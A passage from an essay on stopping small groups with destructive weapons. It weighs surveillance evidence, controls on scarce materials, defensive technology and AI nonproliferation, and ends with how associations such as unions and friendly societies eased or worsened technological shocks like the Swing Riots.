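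*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) covers 86 plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009, of which the authorities foiled 68. In more than 80 per cent of the foiled plots, the first clue came from law enforcement or the public. Tips from the public and informants accounted for about 40 per cent, and in nearly one in five, police noticed signs of terrorism while investigating what looked like an ordinary crime. Intelligence reports supplied the first clue in only 19 per cent, according to The American Prospect. The researchers acknowledge that they may have understated the role of intelligence agencies because they used public sources and mostly domestic cases.

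These figures come from plots that somebody discovered. A plotter who tells nobody and commits no other crime gives neighbours and police very few clues. Strom and colleagues found that lone actors carried out their plots nearly twice as often as groups did. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", posted or planted bombs across the United States for 17 years, killing three people, while the FBI ran one of its most expensive investigations. The FBI identified him only after newspapers printed his manifesto in 1995 and his brother recognised the ideas and the style.

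Even that was a tip from the public. Relatives and friends may notice a change before any official does, but they are less likely to call the police if they expect them to raid the whole neighbourhood. For this reason, Strom and colleagues advise police to avoid racial and religious profiling. A state that frightens its citizens may lose its best source of information, which is one way despotic power can undermine infrastructural power.

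Terrorists' carelessness also helps the police. Schneier's *Why Some Terrorist Attacks Succeed and Others Fail* describes a Homeland Security Institute study of eight plots against aircraft and trains. The study found that what happened before an attack mattered most to the outcome, and it listed the plotters' poor secrecy among the reasons for failure. Airport checks worked best alongside efforts to detect plots during planning. Those efforts would be less effective against more careful plotters, so past detection rates could overstate how well the police would do against them.

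### What phone records added

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, including the numbers, dates and times but not what anyone said. The NSA's director told Congress that its surveillance programmes, including this one, had helped prevent more than 50 possible terrorist events. Bergen, Sterman and colleagues (2014) checked such claims in *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* by examining what first led the authorities to investigate 225 people. All were Americans or US residents whom the authorities had linked to al-Qaeda or its ideology and had charged or killed since September 2001.

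| How the investigation began | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tip from family or local community | 40 | 17.8% |
| Report of suspicious activity from someone else | 19 | 8.4% |
| Informant | 36 | 16.0% |
| Intelligence from the CIA, FBI or others | 18 | 8.0% |
| NSA surveillance of any kind | 17 | 7.6% |
| Routine police work | 12 | 5.3% |
| Suspect publicised his own activity | 9 | 4.0% |
| Nobody prevented the plot | 12 | 5.3% |
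| Unclear | 62 | 27.6% |

Members of the public started at least 59 of the 163 investigations whose origin is known, or 36 per cent. NSA surveillance started 17, or about 10 per cent. The NSA could have played a larger role in secret, but even if it had started every investigation whose origin is unclear, its share of all the cases would be 35 per cent.

The phone records accounted for only four of the 17 people, all in the case of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who sent $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabaab. Nobody in the case was planning an attack on the United States. The FBI waited two months after the NSA's tip before monitoring Moalin's calls, although officials had argued that the database saved valuable time.

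According to a paper in the record of the Senate Judiciary Committee, officials' two main examples were a 2009 plot against the New York subway and the case of Khalid al-Mihdhar, a September 11 hijacker, which they cited as a missed opportunity. But Bergen and colleagues note that the government already knew two of the hijackers were in the country. In their view, agencies needed to understand and share the information they had more than they needed to collect more.

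Benjamin Wittes, co-author of *The Future of Violence*, considered the study fatally flawed. In *A Critique of the New America Foundation's Recent NSA Report* (2014), he objected that the NSA is a foreign intelligence agency, so a list of American suspects and residents is the wrong place to look for its successes. A plot disrupted abroad may never reach an American court. He added that information that did not start an investigation can still be vital to it later, and that 24 of the 105 incidents took place before 2006, when the law first provided for the phone programme in its then-current form.

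These are good objections to judging the whole NSA by the study. In August 2024, for instance, American intelligence helped Austrian police arrest a young man who was planning to attack a Taylor Swift concert in Vienna. Geoffrey Stone, a law professor on President Obama's review panel, likewise thought the difference in value between targeted interception overseas and bulk phone records was "night and day".

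The objections are a much weaker defence of the phone records programme, whose whole purpose was to find links between foreign terrorists and people in the United States. The review panel found that the records had not been essential to preventing any attack. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency whose members could read classified files, reported in January 2014 that it could not identify any case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

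Congress ended the bulk collection in the USA Freedom Act of 2015, which CNAS (2016) counts among the main surveillance reforms of the period. The NSA could still obtain narrower sets of records from phone companies. In 2020 the Oversight Board reported that this narrower program had cost about $100 million over four years and had twice given the FBI information it did not already have. One of those leads resulted in a new investigation.

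### Rare plotters and false alarms

Because plotters are rare, surveillance of everyone can flag far more innocent people than plotters, a problem that better technology only partly solves. Suppose that one person per million in a population of 300 million is plotting an attack, and a computer screens everyone, flagging 99 per cent of plotters and 0.1 per cent of innocent people. It finds 297 of the 300 plotters but also flags about 300,000 innocent people, so someone on the list has only about a one in 1,000 chance of being a plotter.

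Government Technology's *What's the Evidence Mass Surveillance Works?* reports that when the NSA sent the FBI a stream of suspicious phone numbers and email addresses, FBI field offices complained, "You're sending us garbage."

Follow-up checks can help a great deal. If a second test is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, it leaves 294 plotters and about 300 innocent people, so about half the people still on the list are plotters. But the mistakes are often related, and a second test helps only to the extent that it uses information the first one didn't. For example, one program may flag a harmless chemistry student with extreme political views because of his purchases, and another may flag him because of his reading.

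A state can also screen a smaller group. Suppose all 300 plotters need a certain material, and only 30,000 people a year try to buy it. The same screen, applied to those buyers, flags 297 plotters and about 30 innocent people.

| Screen | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, once | 297 | 300,000 |
| Everyone, then an independent second check | 294 | 300 |
| Only the 30,000 buyers of a necessary material | 297 | 30 |
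| Everyone, with a weaker screen (catches 50%, wrongly flags 1%) | 150 | 3 million |

The last row is probably closer to what a real screen could do, and may still be too optimistic. Researchers would need many known plotters to train a program to recognize others, and they have very few. Those few, who include a Japanese cult, a Norwegian loner and an American anthrax researcher, have little in common that an algorithm could use.

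Mass screening can still be useful, depending on what the state does with the people it flags. Spending 20 hours investigating each of the 300,000 would take about 3,300 investigators working full time for a year. A rich country could afford that to stop 297 people who might each kill thousands, although 20 hours might not be enough to expose a careful plotter. If the state jailed everyone flagged, it would imprison about 1,000 innocent people for each plotter, ten times the ratio that Bostrom imagined a frightened public accepting.

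### Scarce materials

Monitoring chokepoints produces far fewer false alarms because the state watches a material that most people never need, so it can leave them alone. Highly enriched uranium is the clearest case. Producing it takes large industrial plants, nearly all of them under government control, and private citizens have no ordinary use for it. If police find some in a car, that alone is enough to show that something is wrong.

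Governments have to guard highly enriched uranium extremely well. The world holds roughly 1,200 tonnes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency treats about 25 kilograms of the fissile isotope, uranium-235, as enough for a bomb. Losing track of 0.01 per cent of the stock would leave about 120 kilograms unaccounted for, or nearly five bombs' worth. Small thefts have occurred. In December 1994, police in Prague seized 2.7 kilograms from people trying to sell it.

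Border detectors are a poor second line of defence, since enriched uranium gives off little radiation and a smuggler can shield it. Much of the progress has come from reducing the number of places that hold the uranium. More than 30 countries have given up all of theirs, often by returning it to the United States or Russia. Good security is one reason no terrorist group has built a nuclear bomb, but it is unclear how much it contributed because nobody knows how many groups made a determined attempt.

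Explosives are harder to control because farmers, cleaners and hairdressers use many of the ingredients. Since 2021 the European Union has banned sales of certain chemicals to the general public above set concentrations, and sellers must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. These rules rely on shop staff to notice odd customers, so they work partly by giving the authorities better tips. In 2011 an American chemical supplier told the FBI about a strange order from Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas, and a freight company was also suspicious. The FBI found bomb-making materials and a list of targets in his flat, and a court sentenced him to life in prison.

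Such a tip helps only if someone acts on it. Breivik had bought a small amount of a chemical from a Polish company that the authorities were watching, and Norwegian customs passed his name to the security service with several dozen others. The service did not follow up the tip before his attacks, although Norway has one of the world's most capable governments and the list was short enough to check by hand.

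Controlling chokepoints offers states the best prospect of stopping small groups reliably, but only where chokepoints exist. The materials for explosives are already widely available, as are those for Bostrom's imaginary bomb of glass and batteries. Pathogens fall in between, since some are scarce and others exist in nature. The companies that make DNA to order may be a useful chokepoint.

### Permission to stop a drone

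Governments can also build capacity after a threat appears. Islamic State was dropping grenades from consumer drones by 2016, but most American police officers had no legal way to stop a drone. Federal law treats drones as aircraft, so shooting one down or jamming its radio could be a crime. In 2018, Congress let some federal agencies do both. In December 2025, six months before the United States was due to co-host the World Cup, Congress extended that power to state and local police who complete federal training.

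European governments acted at about the same time. Drones closed Munich airport twice in two days in October 2025, and within a week the German cabinet approved a bill allowing the federal police to shoot them down.

Legal powers to stop drones are ineffective until police also have the equipment and enough practice to use it over a crowd. Attackers can also adapt. Jamming works against a drone that depends on a radio link, but armies in Ukraine already steer drones through long optical fibres, and an autonomous drone can fly without a link to an operator. It is too early to say how many attacks the new powers will prevent.

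Local police got powers to counter drones nine years after drones dropped grenades over Mosul. Governments had time to learn from incidents abroad and near misses at home because a drone usually kills few people. The same delay after the first engineered pandemic would do far more harm. But the drone case also shows that democracies can strengthen their police in a narrow area through ordinary legislation, without watching everybody.

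### The weakest state

In 2014, Hendrix and Young used France as their example of a state that handles terrorism well. In November 2015, gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. Islamic State had planned the attacks in Syria, and the attackers used Belgium as their base, both places beyond the reach of French administrative capacity.

The share of plots that states stop depends heavily on whether plotters move to countries with weak policing. Suppose that 190 countries each stop 99 per cent of the plots prepared on their territory and three stop only 10 per cent. If plotters are spread evenly among the 193, the police stop 97.6 per cent of plots overall. If one plotter in ten moves to a weak country, the figure falls to about 90 per cent, and if all of them move, it falls to 10 per cent. In that last case, better policing in the 190 capable countries would stop no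 more plots, except perhaps at their borders.

Plotters do not move so easily in practice. Hendrix and Young cite research suggesting that a completely collapsed state makes a poor base, because local people may turn on foreigners and other countries can attack without much resistance. Al-Qaeda lost its Afghan laboratory to such an attack. A place with working electricity, passable roads and officials who ask few questions would suit a small group much better. Hendrix and Young also cite a study by Brian Lai, which found that weaker states, measured by their economies, produce more cross-border terrorism.

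The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan led a black market network that sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. It did business through Dubai and had parts made by a factory in Malaysia, which had no law adequate to stop it. After the network was exposed, the United Nations Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004. Unlike a treaty, the resolution binds states that never agreed to it. It requires every state to outlaw attempts by non-state groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to secure the related materials and control their export.

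UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-state actors, has a mixed record. More than 180 of the 193 member states have reported at least once on what they have done to implement it, and Malaysia passed a modern export-control law in 2010. But the reports mainly describe a country's laws and give little evidence of whether anyone inspects its laboratories. A small, poor state may have nobody trained to do so. The committee that oversees the resolution can offer advice and match governments with donors, but it has no inspectors of its own and cannot punish a state for doing nothing. Controls also tend to be less complete for biological materials than for nuclear ones, when the reverse would be better if pathogens are the weapon a small group is most likely to make.

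Rich states could pay for more of this work. Hendrix and Young point out that much American counterterrorism aid has gone to the armies of countries with weak bureaucracies, and their results suggest that it may have made terrorism there worse. Young argues in *Weapon of the Weak?* that Iraq and Afghanistan needed the rule of law and responsive institutions more than strong armies. Training a customs service is slow, but on this evidence it is a better use of aid than buying tanks.

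Aid helps only where a government wants it, so Bostrom calls for global governance strong enough to deal with a state that refuses it. Governments have not created such an authority even for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, still has no inspectorate, and negotiations to add inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

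## Could defence and resilience make stronger policing unnecessary?

Defence has a large advantage over policing because it can work without anyone finding the attacker or persuading a foreign government to look for him. An air filter, for example, works equally well against a virus whether it came from a bat or from a laboratory in a country with no inspectors. If defences were good enough, the insufficiency premise would fail, and society could tolerate small groups having highly destructive weapons without stronger policing.

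In the inequality from the first section, better defences lower *s*, the share of attacks that get through. Resilience, the ability to limit the damage of an attack and recover from it, lowers *L*, the number of deaths in a successful attack. Both make extra policing less valuable. Suppose new police powers would stop two attacks that would each kill 10,000 people, saving 20,000 lives. If clean air and quick treatment cut the toll to 1,000 per attack, the same powers would save 2,000 lives but intrude on everyone just as much.

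### Protection first

Bostrom calls the general strategy differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks. This can help even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, because a vaccine is far more useful if it arrives two years before the weapon it protects against than two years after.

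Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned this into a political programme in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls it defensive acceleration, or d/acc. The "d" also stands for "decentralised" and "democratic", because he wants protective technologies that don't give more power to a central authority. He argues that Switzerland's mountains helped it keep a government that leaves so much to its cantons. Where attack is easy, he expects a war of all against all followed by rule by the strongest, much as Hobbes did.

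Buterin thinks good defences remove some of the reasons for coercion. Governments have less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers if computers are secure, and less reason to pursue people who spread a disease if vaccines arrive quickly.

### Stopping an epidemic without finding its author

Balvi, a fund that Buterin helped create, has paid for work on air filtering, cheap tests, masks, vaccines, software that looks for early signs of epidemics in public data, and far-UVC lamps, which use ultraviolet light to kill germs in the air. He compares this work to that of the nineteenth-century engineers who defeated cholera by cleaning the water supply.

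His follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), describes a fictional pandemic in 2042. Filters already clean the air in most buildings, and pocket air testers can detect the virus within a day of it being sequenced. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. The disease disappears in two months, before most people have done anything else about it.

The story is fiction, but simple arithmetic shows how it could work. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and clean air halves that to 1.5. If 60 per cent of infected people find out in time and avoid three-quarters of the infections they would have caused, the figure falls by 45 per cent, to about 0.8. In the simplest model of an epidemic, either measure alone would still leave more than half the population infected. With both, an attack that initially infected 1,000 people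 would end after about 5,700 infections in total.

Vaccines take longer to deploy than filters and masks. The first Covid vaccine to complete large trials won approval almost eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Even if the next vaccine took only 100 days, an outbreak that began with 100 people and doubled every five days would reach about 100 million infections in that time. If filters and masks slowed the doubling to every ten days, it would reach about 100,000. So the measures that work against any airborne disease have to come first, to slow the spread until a vaccine is ready.

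These numbers assume the filters are already in place and that people cooperate. Filters would not help against a disease that spread through food or insects, and an attacker might choose such a disease for that reason. Early detection would also help less against a disease that people passed on for weeks before feeling ill.

### Finding the flaws first

In computing, defenders can try to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers exploit them. Buterin also recommends formal verification (mathematical proof that a program does what it should) and sandboxing, which confines a program to keep a break-in from spreading. But tools that find flaws help attackers too, so it isn't obvious whether attackers or defenders gain more when the tools improve.

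*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how the offence–defence balance changes when both sides invest more. This balance compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to defend successfully. The paper gives the example of a country building a wall along its border. If the wall covers only half the border, the enemy can walk round it, so the second half is worth far more than the first. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940.

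Their model of software has the same structure. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*.

With 100 flaws and two equally capable sides, this gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
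|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

Better tools on both sides therefore help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and help the defender after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the short-term effect of automated tools is ambiguous, partly because two sides using similar tools may find the same flaws, which favours the defender.

A small group may need only one flaw. If the defender finds 90 of the 100 flaws and the attacker finds only 10, there is still a 67 per cent chance that the attacker has at least one that the defender missed. If the defender finds 99, the chance drops to 10 per cent. As with the wall, most of the benefit comes from finding the last ten.

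The model also assumes that programmers add no new flaws in the meantime and that a flaw is harmless once the defender knows about it. The second assumption failed in the WannaCry attack of May 2017. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it, and hospitals in England had to cancel appointments and divert ambulances.

### Which threats favour defence

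Garfinkel and Dafoe's reasoning works when a fully defended point is safe, the defender has the resources to defend every point, and holding every point is enough to defeat the attack. Software could come close to meeting these conditions if its owners install security updates promptly. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence against drone swarms may also meet them, but that missile defence probably doesn't.

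They leave pathogens to future work. A vaccine usually protects against one disease, so an attacker could probably get around it by switching to another, whereas an air filter removes most airborne particles whatever they contain. Defence against pathogens therefore looks most promising where it doesn't depend on predicting which pathogen an attacker will use, though it does little for the first people exposed.

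Defence is weakest against nuclear bombs, for which Bostrom suspects no protective technology may be possible. Guns and trucks also favour the attacker, because crowds gather on thousands of streets that bollards don't protect. But these attacks kill few enough people that countries have lived with them.

### Keep it from them, or prepare for it?

AI might help small groups with both pathogens and hacking, and in 2025 researchers argued over how to respond. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* summarises their three methods as tracking advanced chips, securing the trained parameters of dangerous models, and adding safeguards so that models refuse to help with attacks.

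Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts most of the reasoning behind this. She agrees that AI could make terrible attacks easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society cannot now reliably stop them, which are roughly the access, intent and insufficiency premises. But she objects that restricting access indefinitely would not work. The most advanced models always need enormous computing power, so governments can keep track of who builds them. An attacker, however, only needs a model that is capable enough for the attack, such as hacking a power grid, and the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls quickly. She says a task that needs a world-class computing cluster may run on a good gaming computer a couple of years later.

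She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by guarding a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would suspect anyone with a large garden, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective over time.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from a calmer view of AI. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue for resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, and warn that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI could make matters much worse. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they reply to a critic who thought AI's unpredictable new abilities justified restricting what companies release. Downes, who disagrees with them, quotes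 three of their objections: such interventions restrict people because of harms that have not happened, limit the liberty of people who are not directly responsible, and bypass the normal processes of government.

Those objections apply at least as strongly to Bostrom's freedom tag as to controls on AI. They are less convincing when a single failure could kill millions, because waiting for demonstrated harm would mean waiting for the disaster. Resilience also has to be built before the disaster, and a government that won't act on anticipated harms may not fund it.

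Advocates of adaptation and advocates of nonproliferation disagree less than the titles of their work suggest. Toner supports short delays before dangerous capabilities become public, and finds that many people who call for nonproliferation want a delay of only a year or two. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats adaptation as a complement to limits on what AI can do. The two sides still disagree about whether society can finish preparing before the restrictions stop working.

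### Four months to prepare

Toner calls the time between when a capability first appears and when it becomes widespread an "adaptation buffer". During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. One measure of the buffer is how far the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best models of any kind. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at about four months overall. In July, AISI put it at four to seven months on cyber tasks for two leading models.

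These are snapshots, and a single release could change the gap. If they hold, an ability that first appeared in April 2026 would be available to anyone between August and November. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that in April the hacking ability of Claude Mythos led the American treasury secretary and Federal Reserve chairman to hold an urgent meeting with the heads of banks.

The true buffer may be longer or shorter than the gap. Large open models need expensive hardware, though attackers can rent it. In biology, an attacker with a good model still needs materials and laboratory skills, which may take much longer to get. But some attackers don't have to wait for open models. Small Wars Journal also describes Anthropic's finding in September 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to try to break into technology companies, banks and government agencies. Toner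 adds that a new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking.

Four months is enough time for some defences but not others. A browser company can send a fix to most of its users within days. A hospital or water company may have to test the fix on old equipment and shut the equipment down to install it, and many of WannaCry's victims had not installed the relevant fix two months after its release. A country could buy masks in four months if factories had spare capacity, but it could not refit its ventilation systems or develop the universal flu vaccine Toner recommends, which researchers have pursued for decades.

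Work on most physical defences has to begin before the capability they guard against appears, which makes forecasting valuable. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help beginners create known biological threats, and Toner argued that the buffer for that capability had already begun. The laboratory trial that summer found no clear benefit for beginners. Anyone who acted on OpenAI's warning would therefore have had some extra months, though perhaps not the years it takes to improve ventilation.

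Some people argue that defenders will always be able to use the newest models against attackers with older ones. Toner thinks this will help in some cases. A better model may find a flaw in a pump in an hour, but somebody still has to switch the pump off and install the repair.

In an emergency, Buterin would go much further to gain time. He was thinking mainly of superintelligent AI. He would prefer to rely on legal liability, but if that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a permit every week. This is a remarkable amount of central power for a supporter of decentralisation to accept, and it would do little about small models already running on home computers. He regards it as a stopgap because he expects laptops to be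 able to do what today's supercomputers can in about five years.

### Who pays for the filters?

Nielsen raises the most serious difficulty with relying on defence instead of a strong state, which is that markets supply too little safety. Much of safety is close to a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they paid. Suppose that cleaning the air in an office costs the owner $10,000 a year, saves him $4,000 in sick leave, and saves people elsewhere $20,000 by slowing the spread of disease. The total benefit is well above the cost, but the owner won't pay for it because he would lose $6,000 a year. Nielsen finds that neither Bostrom nor Buterin has solved this problem.

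Buterin largely agrees. He wants protective technology to be open for anyone to copy, and concedes that this often leaves no way to make money from it. Balvi grew out of a windfall in the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu, and a society cannot plan its pandemic defences around such windfalls.

Buterin has worked on ways to pay for public goods without central planning. In quadratic funding, for example, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. It gets $10,000 if 100 people give $1 each, but only $100 if one person gives $100. This helps direct money to projects with broad support, but donors or taxpayers must still supply the other $9,900 in the first case. Buterin admits that such schemes can become popularity contests in which obscure but essential work gets nothing, and monitoring sewage for disease seems likely to be that kind of work.

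Liability needs less public money. Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI system takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would move deterrence from attackers, some of whom don't fear punishment, to owners, most of whom do. But owners can't pay more than they have, so they face the same threat of bankruptcy whether their negligence helps to kill a hundred people or a million. The scheme also needs courts that can work out what happened and make a powerful company pay.

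Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (July 2026), Jackson was still arguing that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy. Governments get little credit for preventing an epidemic, because voters notice the spending but not the epidemic it prevented.

### A state that knows its buildings

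Defence therefore needs a capable state, but not one that can watch everybody. The state must be able to raise money, buy equipment years before anyone uses it, set standards for ventilation and software, check that owners meet them, and get masks or vaccines to every district within days. This infrastructural power resembles the administrative capacity that Hendrix and Young associated with fewer terrorist attacks.

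A state that relies on defence and resilience mostly collects information about things and populations. An inspector needs to know how often a building's air changes, not what its occupants believe. A sewage sample can show that a virus has reached a town without identifying anyone who has it. Officials who wanted to abuse their power could do much less to their critics with a ventilation standard than with an archive of everyone's conversations.

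Partial success is also worth more in defence than in policing. As the figures on interception showed, a police force that misses one plotter in ten may allow a catastrophe. If a tenth of buildings ignore the ventilation rules, a disease spreads a little faster, but the others still slow it.

Defence and policing are not completely separate. During an outbreak, a health department may want to trace contacts and order people to stay at home. Buterin thinks the compulsory measures used against Covid caused a political backlash that could last for decades, and he blames central authority for the World Health Organization's slowness to accept that the disease was airborne. Good ventilation reduces the need for such orders, but a government that had failed to install it would probably turn to them first.

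Police would still be needed, because air filters don't protect against explosives or stolen uranium, and even a contained epidemic kills some of the people it reaches first. But defence can weaken the case for extending surveillance from the buyers of a few dangerous materials to everyone. That case is strongest for contagious pathogens, which are also the weapons against which cleaner air and faster vaccines could save the most lives.

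## When do associations soften technological upheaval, and when do they make it worse?

Filters and vaccines save lives only if people use them, and a government that makes them compulsory may provoke a backlash. People often follow the advice of groups closer to them, such as a union, a church or a doctors' association. If these associations help people through a technological shock, the state has less to do and fewer people become angry enough to attack anybody, but associations can also spread the shock and leave the state with more to do. Nobody has lived through an engineered pandemic, so the evidence comes from other disruptive technologies, mostly machines that destroyed jobs.

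### Tocqueville and Polanyi

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who toured the United States in 1831 and 1832, observed in *Democracy in America* (1835 and 1840) that Americans formed associations for almost everything, from building churches to fighting drunkenness. They started new projects this way, while the French would expect the government to start them and the English would expect a great lord to do it. He thought Americans needed associations because citizens of a democracy are more equal but individually weak, and achieve little unless they learn to cooperate. A powerful aristocrat can get things done alone because so many people depend on him.

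Tocqueville also warned that people who leave all this work to the government lose the habit of acting together, so they need the state even more, and it grows again. If he was right, a state that takes on new duties to protect people from technology may leave them less able to protect themselves. This loss belongs in *C*, the harm from added state power, though it would be very hard to measure.

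He had reservations about political associations. He observed that many Europeans saw them as a weapon for fighting the government, and he feared that complete freedom to form them could lead an inexperienced people into anarchy.

A century later, the economic historian Karl Polanyi studied industrial England in *The Great Transformation* (1944). He argued that a market economy treats labour and land as goods, although nobody produces them for sale. Labour is what people do with their lives, and land is part of nature. Leaving both entirely to the market would ruin many people, so as markets spread, people protected themselves with factory laws, unions and tariffs. Polanyi called this the "double movement".

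Karl Polanyi thought the speed of a change could matter as much as its direction. The Crown failed to stop landlords in Tudor England from fencing off fields for sheep, but he believed it slowed them enough for many of the people they displaced to find other work. He did not think a society's efforts to protect itself always ended well, and he saw fascism as another response to the failure of the market economy between the world wars.

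### The same abilities, used differently

An association can soften a shock by pooling its members' losses, bargaining over how employers introduce a machine, telling the government what is happening locally, and enforcing norms against violence. It can make the shock worse by blocking a useful change, organising violence, deepening divisions, and sheltering dangerous members. The same abilities often produce both kinds of effect.

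| What the association can do | How this softens a shock | How this makes it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Collect money from members | Supports those who lose their income | Pays for a campaign against a useful machine, or for weapons |
| Negotiate as a single body | Accepts the machine in return for compensation | Refuses the machine altogether |
| Know its members well | Tells the authorities who needs help or has become dangerous | Hides dangerous members from the authorities |
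| Build trust and shared rules | Restrains members who want to use force | Makes it easier to recruit members for violence against outsiders |

Japanese police hesitated to investigate Aum Shinrikyo because the law recognised it as a religious body, while members of the public have exposed many plots by reporting people they knew. Counting a country's associations therefore won't show whether they are likely to help.

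### Threshing machines

Before mechanisation, English farm labourers earned up to half their winter income by threshing (beating harvested grain to loosen it from the husks). With a horse-powered threshing machine, one worker could do the work of five. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to riot, and the unrest spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities over the next two years. Threatening letters were often signed "Captain Swing", the name of an imaginary leader. The army eventually put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

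Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested how much threshing machines contributed to the riots. They searched nearly 119,000 issues of 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned the machines, such as notices of farms for sale. They added machines listed in agricultural surveys and compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6 per cent of parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1 per cent of those with at least one.

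This comparison could be misleading, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil to estimate the machines' effect. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so parishes with clay soil had fewer machines. There is no obvious other way that clay would affect riots, and before 1830, parishes with lighter soil had been no more violent than the rest. Looking only at the differences in machine numbers that soil explains, they estimate that each extra machine led to between 6.4 and 6.6 more riots.

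Taken literally, that figure is too high. At that rate, the roughly 600 machines in the records would account for some 3,800 riots, well above the actual number. The figure is probably inflated because most machines never appeared in the records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these (11 per cent) had an advertisement that mentioned one. If the records include about one machine in nine, each actual machine led to roughly 0.7 riots. This correction is crude, but it still implies that the machines were a major cause.

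The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of the parishes closest to a manufacturing centre as in the other half, presumably because labourers who lost their winter work could move to a town. The link was stronger where landlords had enclosed more of the common land on which labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive because they rest on simple correlations, as the soil method is too imprecise when applied to half the parishes. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth compared the riots to a wildfire and said the question is why the forest was dry, since somebody will always throw a match.

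Though neither of these factors is an association, they suggest that to prevent riots, an association would have had to give people money to get through the winter or help them find work elsewhere.

The labourers had little chance to build an association. Parliament had legalised unions in 1824, but in 1834 a court sentenced six farm workers from the Dorset village of Tolpuddle to seven years' transportation to Australia. They had formed a union, the Friendly Society of Agricultural Labourers, and the court convicted them of administering secret oaths. A labourer who set fire to a barn at night risked hanging, but he didn't need an organisation with a list of members. The historian Eric Hobsbawm described earlier machine-breaking as "collective bargaining by riot", and people would have had reason to bargain that way if the authorities punished them for forming unions.

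The riots may also have held back useful technology. An earlier working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reports in its abstract that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the affected areas. The published article does not repeat this claim, so it deserves less weight than the paper's other findings.

### Sick clubs and unions

Workers elsewhere in Britain did have organisations that pooled losses. Members of a friendly society paid in a small sum each week, and the society paid them when they were ill and covered their funerals. Friendly societies had about 700,000 members in England and Wales in 1803, and more than six million in Britain by 1910.

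An association's ability to insure its members depends partly on whether their misfortunes are related. If a club has 100 members, each with a 10 per cent chance of being too ill to work at some point in the year, and their illnesses are unrelated, it should expect about ten claims. The chance of more than 20 is less than one in a thousand, so a fund that can pay 20 claims is almost always safe.

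Now suppose that all 100 members are threshers, and that there is a 10 per cent chance each year that local farmers will buy machines and dismiss all the threshers. The average is still ten claims a year, but there are none in most years and 100 in a year when the farmers buy machines. A fund that can pay only 20 claims goes bankrupt just when its members need it. Mostly for this reason, ordinary friendly societies insured people against sickness and death but seldom against unemployment.

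Some craft unions did more. The Amalgamated Society of Engineers, founded in 1851, paid benefits to unemployed members. Several unions also ran a "tramping" system, in which a member looking for work could walk from town to town and get a bed and a little money from the local branch in each. This gave him some of the opportunity to leave that a farm labourer had if he lived near a factory town. But these unions mostly served skilled men who could afford the contributions, which farm labourers could not.

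Unemployment insurance is safer when many trades share the cost, because a machine that ruins one trade usually doesn't harm most others. In 1901 the Belgian city of Ghent began adding public money to unions' unemployment benefits, and several European countries copied it. The government could spread the cost more widely than a union could, because taxpayers worked in every trade. It left the unions to judge whether a member was really unable to find work, which they could do better because they knew the local employers. Denmark and Sweden still have versions of this system.

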